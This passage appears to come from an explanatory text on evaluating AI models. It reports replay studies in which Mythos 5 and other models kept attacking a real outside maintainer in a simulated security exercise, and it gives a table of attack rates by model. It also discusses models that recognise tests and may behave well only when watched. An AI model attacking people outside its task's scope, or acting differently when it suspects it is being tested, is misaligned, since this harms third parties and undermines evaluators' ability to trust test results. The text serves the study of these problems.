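Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested whether it would. Models on long tasks periodically summarise their work and continue from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission and removed misleading words such as "persona". They then added statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise, or that the internet was real. They ran the model 25 times at each of nine levels, from no added statements to 16. Another program simulated the tools, so nothing the model did could reach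 anyone.

The added facts made no difference to what Mythos 5 did. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, which puts its true stopping rate below about 11 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The facts did change its answers to direct questions. With about four facts added, it answered more often than not that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope.

When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, Mythos 5 stopped in 22 of 25 runs. It therefore responded strongly to an explicit prohibition, but not to facts that should have led it to the same decision. With three failures in 25 runs, the true failure rate could plausibly be from about 3 to 31 per cent. Järviniemi and colleagues also point out that rules about scope would usually come from a developer or user rather than the model's own summary, so a prohibition from either of them might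 have a different effect. Every run also restarted from the same point in a single incident, with the attack already under way.

The replay shows that asking a model what it would be wrong to do, though easier than testing its behavior, can mislead an evaluator about what it will do. Five other models, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, also frequently continued the attack when they said it would harm a real person. For some of them, the result depended on how the question was worded. When the models were asked only whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5 and two other Claude models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

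In a broader experiment, the researchers put eight models in 100 simulated security exercises and recorded how often each one tried to deliver an attack on an outside party. They also examined the written reasoning to see why the models stopped short in the other runs.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
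| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 both have perfect scores, but much of GPT-5.5's score seems due to luck. If it mostly stopped because an attack was too difficult, it might not stop in an exercise where attacking was easier, or after an upgrade that made it more skilful. This evidence is indirect, because a model's written reasoning may not be what produced its behaviour, and the researchers found some of the reasoning hard to classify.

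### When the model suspects a test

A model that can detect when it is being tested could follow instructions only when it thinks someone is checking. Its test results would be the same as those of a model that always follows instructions, just as the two assistants did equally well when the languages matched. An evaluator can vary the wording, the tools and the task, but not the fact that the model is being tested. They can only vary whether the situation looks like a test.

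Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 per cent of the simulated exercises, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified such a test 45 per cent of the time. Later Anthropic models suspected a test much more often and attacked much less. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether those models are better behaved or better at recognising tests. Researchers look for such suspicion partly in a model's written reasoning, but UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

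A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose a system never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and misbehaves with probability *m* when it doesn't. If it is suspicious in a share *s* of situations, then

misbehaviour rate = (1 − *s*) × *m*.

Let *m* be 20 per cent. If the system is suspicious in 90 per cent of tests but only 1 per cent of real use, evaluators will measure a rate of 2 per cent, but users will experience a rate of 19.8 per cent.

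One response is to count only the runs in which the model showed no suspicion. If the model is suspicious in 96 per cent of 300 runs, only 12 are left. Finding no failures in 12 runs rules out only failure rates above about 22 per cent, whereas finding none in all 300 would have ruled out any rate above 1 per cent. The 12 may also be unusual in other ways, such as being shorter or easier.

A model could mention that it might be in a test and still behave exactly as it would have otherwise. A zero score from such a model is compatible with good behaviour everywhere, but it is much weaker evidence of it than the same score from a model that took the situation to be real.

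Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat real situations as unreal, as Mythos 5 did with the maintainer. In four other incidents that Anthropic investigated, a testing partner told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. A model that behaves worse when it believes nobody can get hurt may do more harm in tests than in use, so the two kinds of suspicion bias results in opposite directions. In 89 per cent of the simulated exercises, GPT-6 Astra concluded that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32 per cent attack rate may overstate how often it would attack with real tools, though the attacks were out of scope even for a simulation.

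Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence. They cite OpenAI's finding that a model wrongly indicated it was in a simulation in 0.76 per cent of its real internal work. A model that will attack when it thinks the target is simulated could therefore harm real people by mistake.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested makes it harder to say which situations are nearby. A test could match real use in every request, file and tool, yet contain a small detail that reveals it is a test. By most measures of distance, the two situations would be almost identical. But if the model's behaviour depends on that detail, its successes in the test are weak evidence of how it will behave in real use. Such details are difficult to hide. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes (closed testing environments) had identified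 the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was, despite precautions.

### Realistic tests and controlled changes

Safety concerns how easily a system could fail in the situations it actually meets, so it calls for tests that resemble real use. An evaluator would draw requests from usage records, give the system its usual tools and permissions, and let tasks run to their usual length. Such tests give a model fewer cues that it is being tested, and their failure rates are a better guide to failure rates in real use. After release, developers can also check samples of the system's real work, which avoids the problem that a system may behave differently when tested.

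Realistic tests do not separate features that normally occur together. If people who want French answers nearly always write in French, a representative sample of their requests will contain few that show whether the assistant is following the instruction or matching the language of the request. The CoinRun agent would have kept passing tests on levels exactly like those it was trained on. A realistic sample also becomes outdated when people start using the system differently. Realism can be dangerous too, since the internet access that made AISI's exercise more like real conditions also allowed the model to affect real people. Anthropic notes that such access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber testing.

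Testing for sensitivity requires changing one factor and keeping the rest fixed, as researchers did when they moved the coin, changed the AI's name or added a fact to a summary. If the behaviour changes, the evaluator knows that factor caused the change. The classifier that mistook huskies for wolves would have immediately failed a test that changed only the snow.

But testers have to think of a factor before they can vary it. Moving the coin did not show whether the agent was following the direction or the wall, and a test for one substitute can miss another. Changing ten two-valued features that might accompany an instruction one at a time takes 11 tests, including the original, while trying every combination takes 1,024. Edited situations can also be artificial. In one replay with the added prohibition, Mythos 5 noticed that statements in its summary contradicted each other and kept attacking.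 An oddity like that might make another model suspect a test.

The replay study combined the two approaches by changing one kind of fact in a real record. Developers could do the same with ordinary work, for instance by taking a real request for a French answer and translating only the message around it. They should also keep some of these separating cases out of training. Once a developer has trained the assistant on English messages that ask for French, the assistant's success on more of them is weaker evidence, and the test will need a different separation, such as a German message that asks for Spanish.
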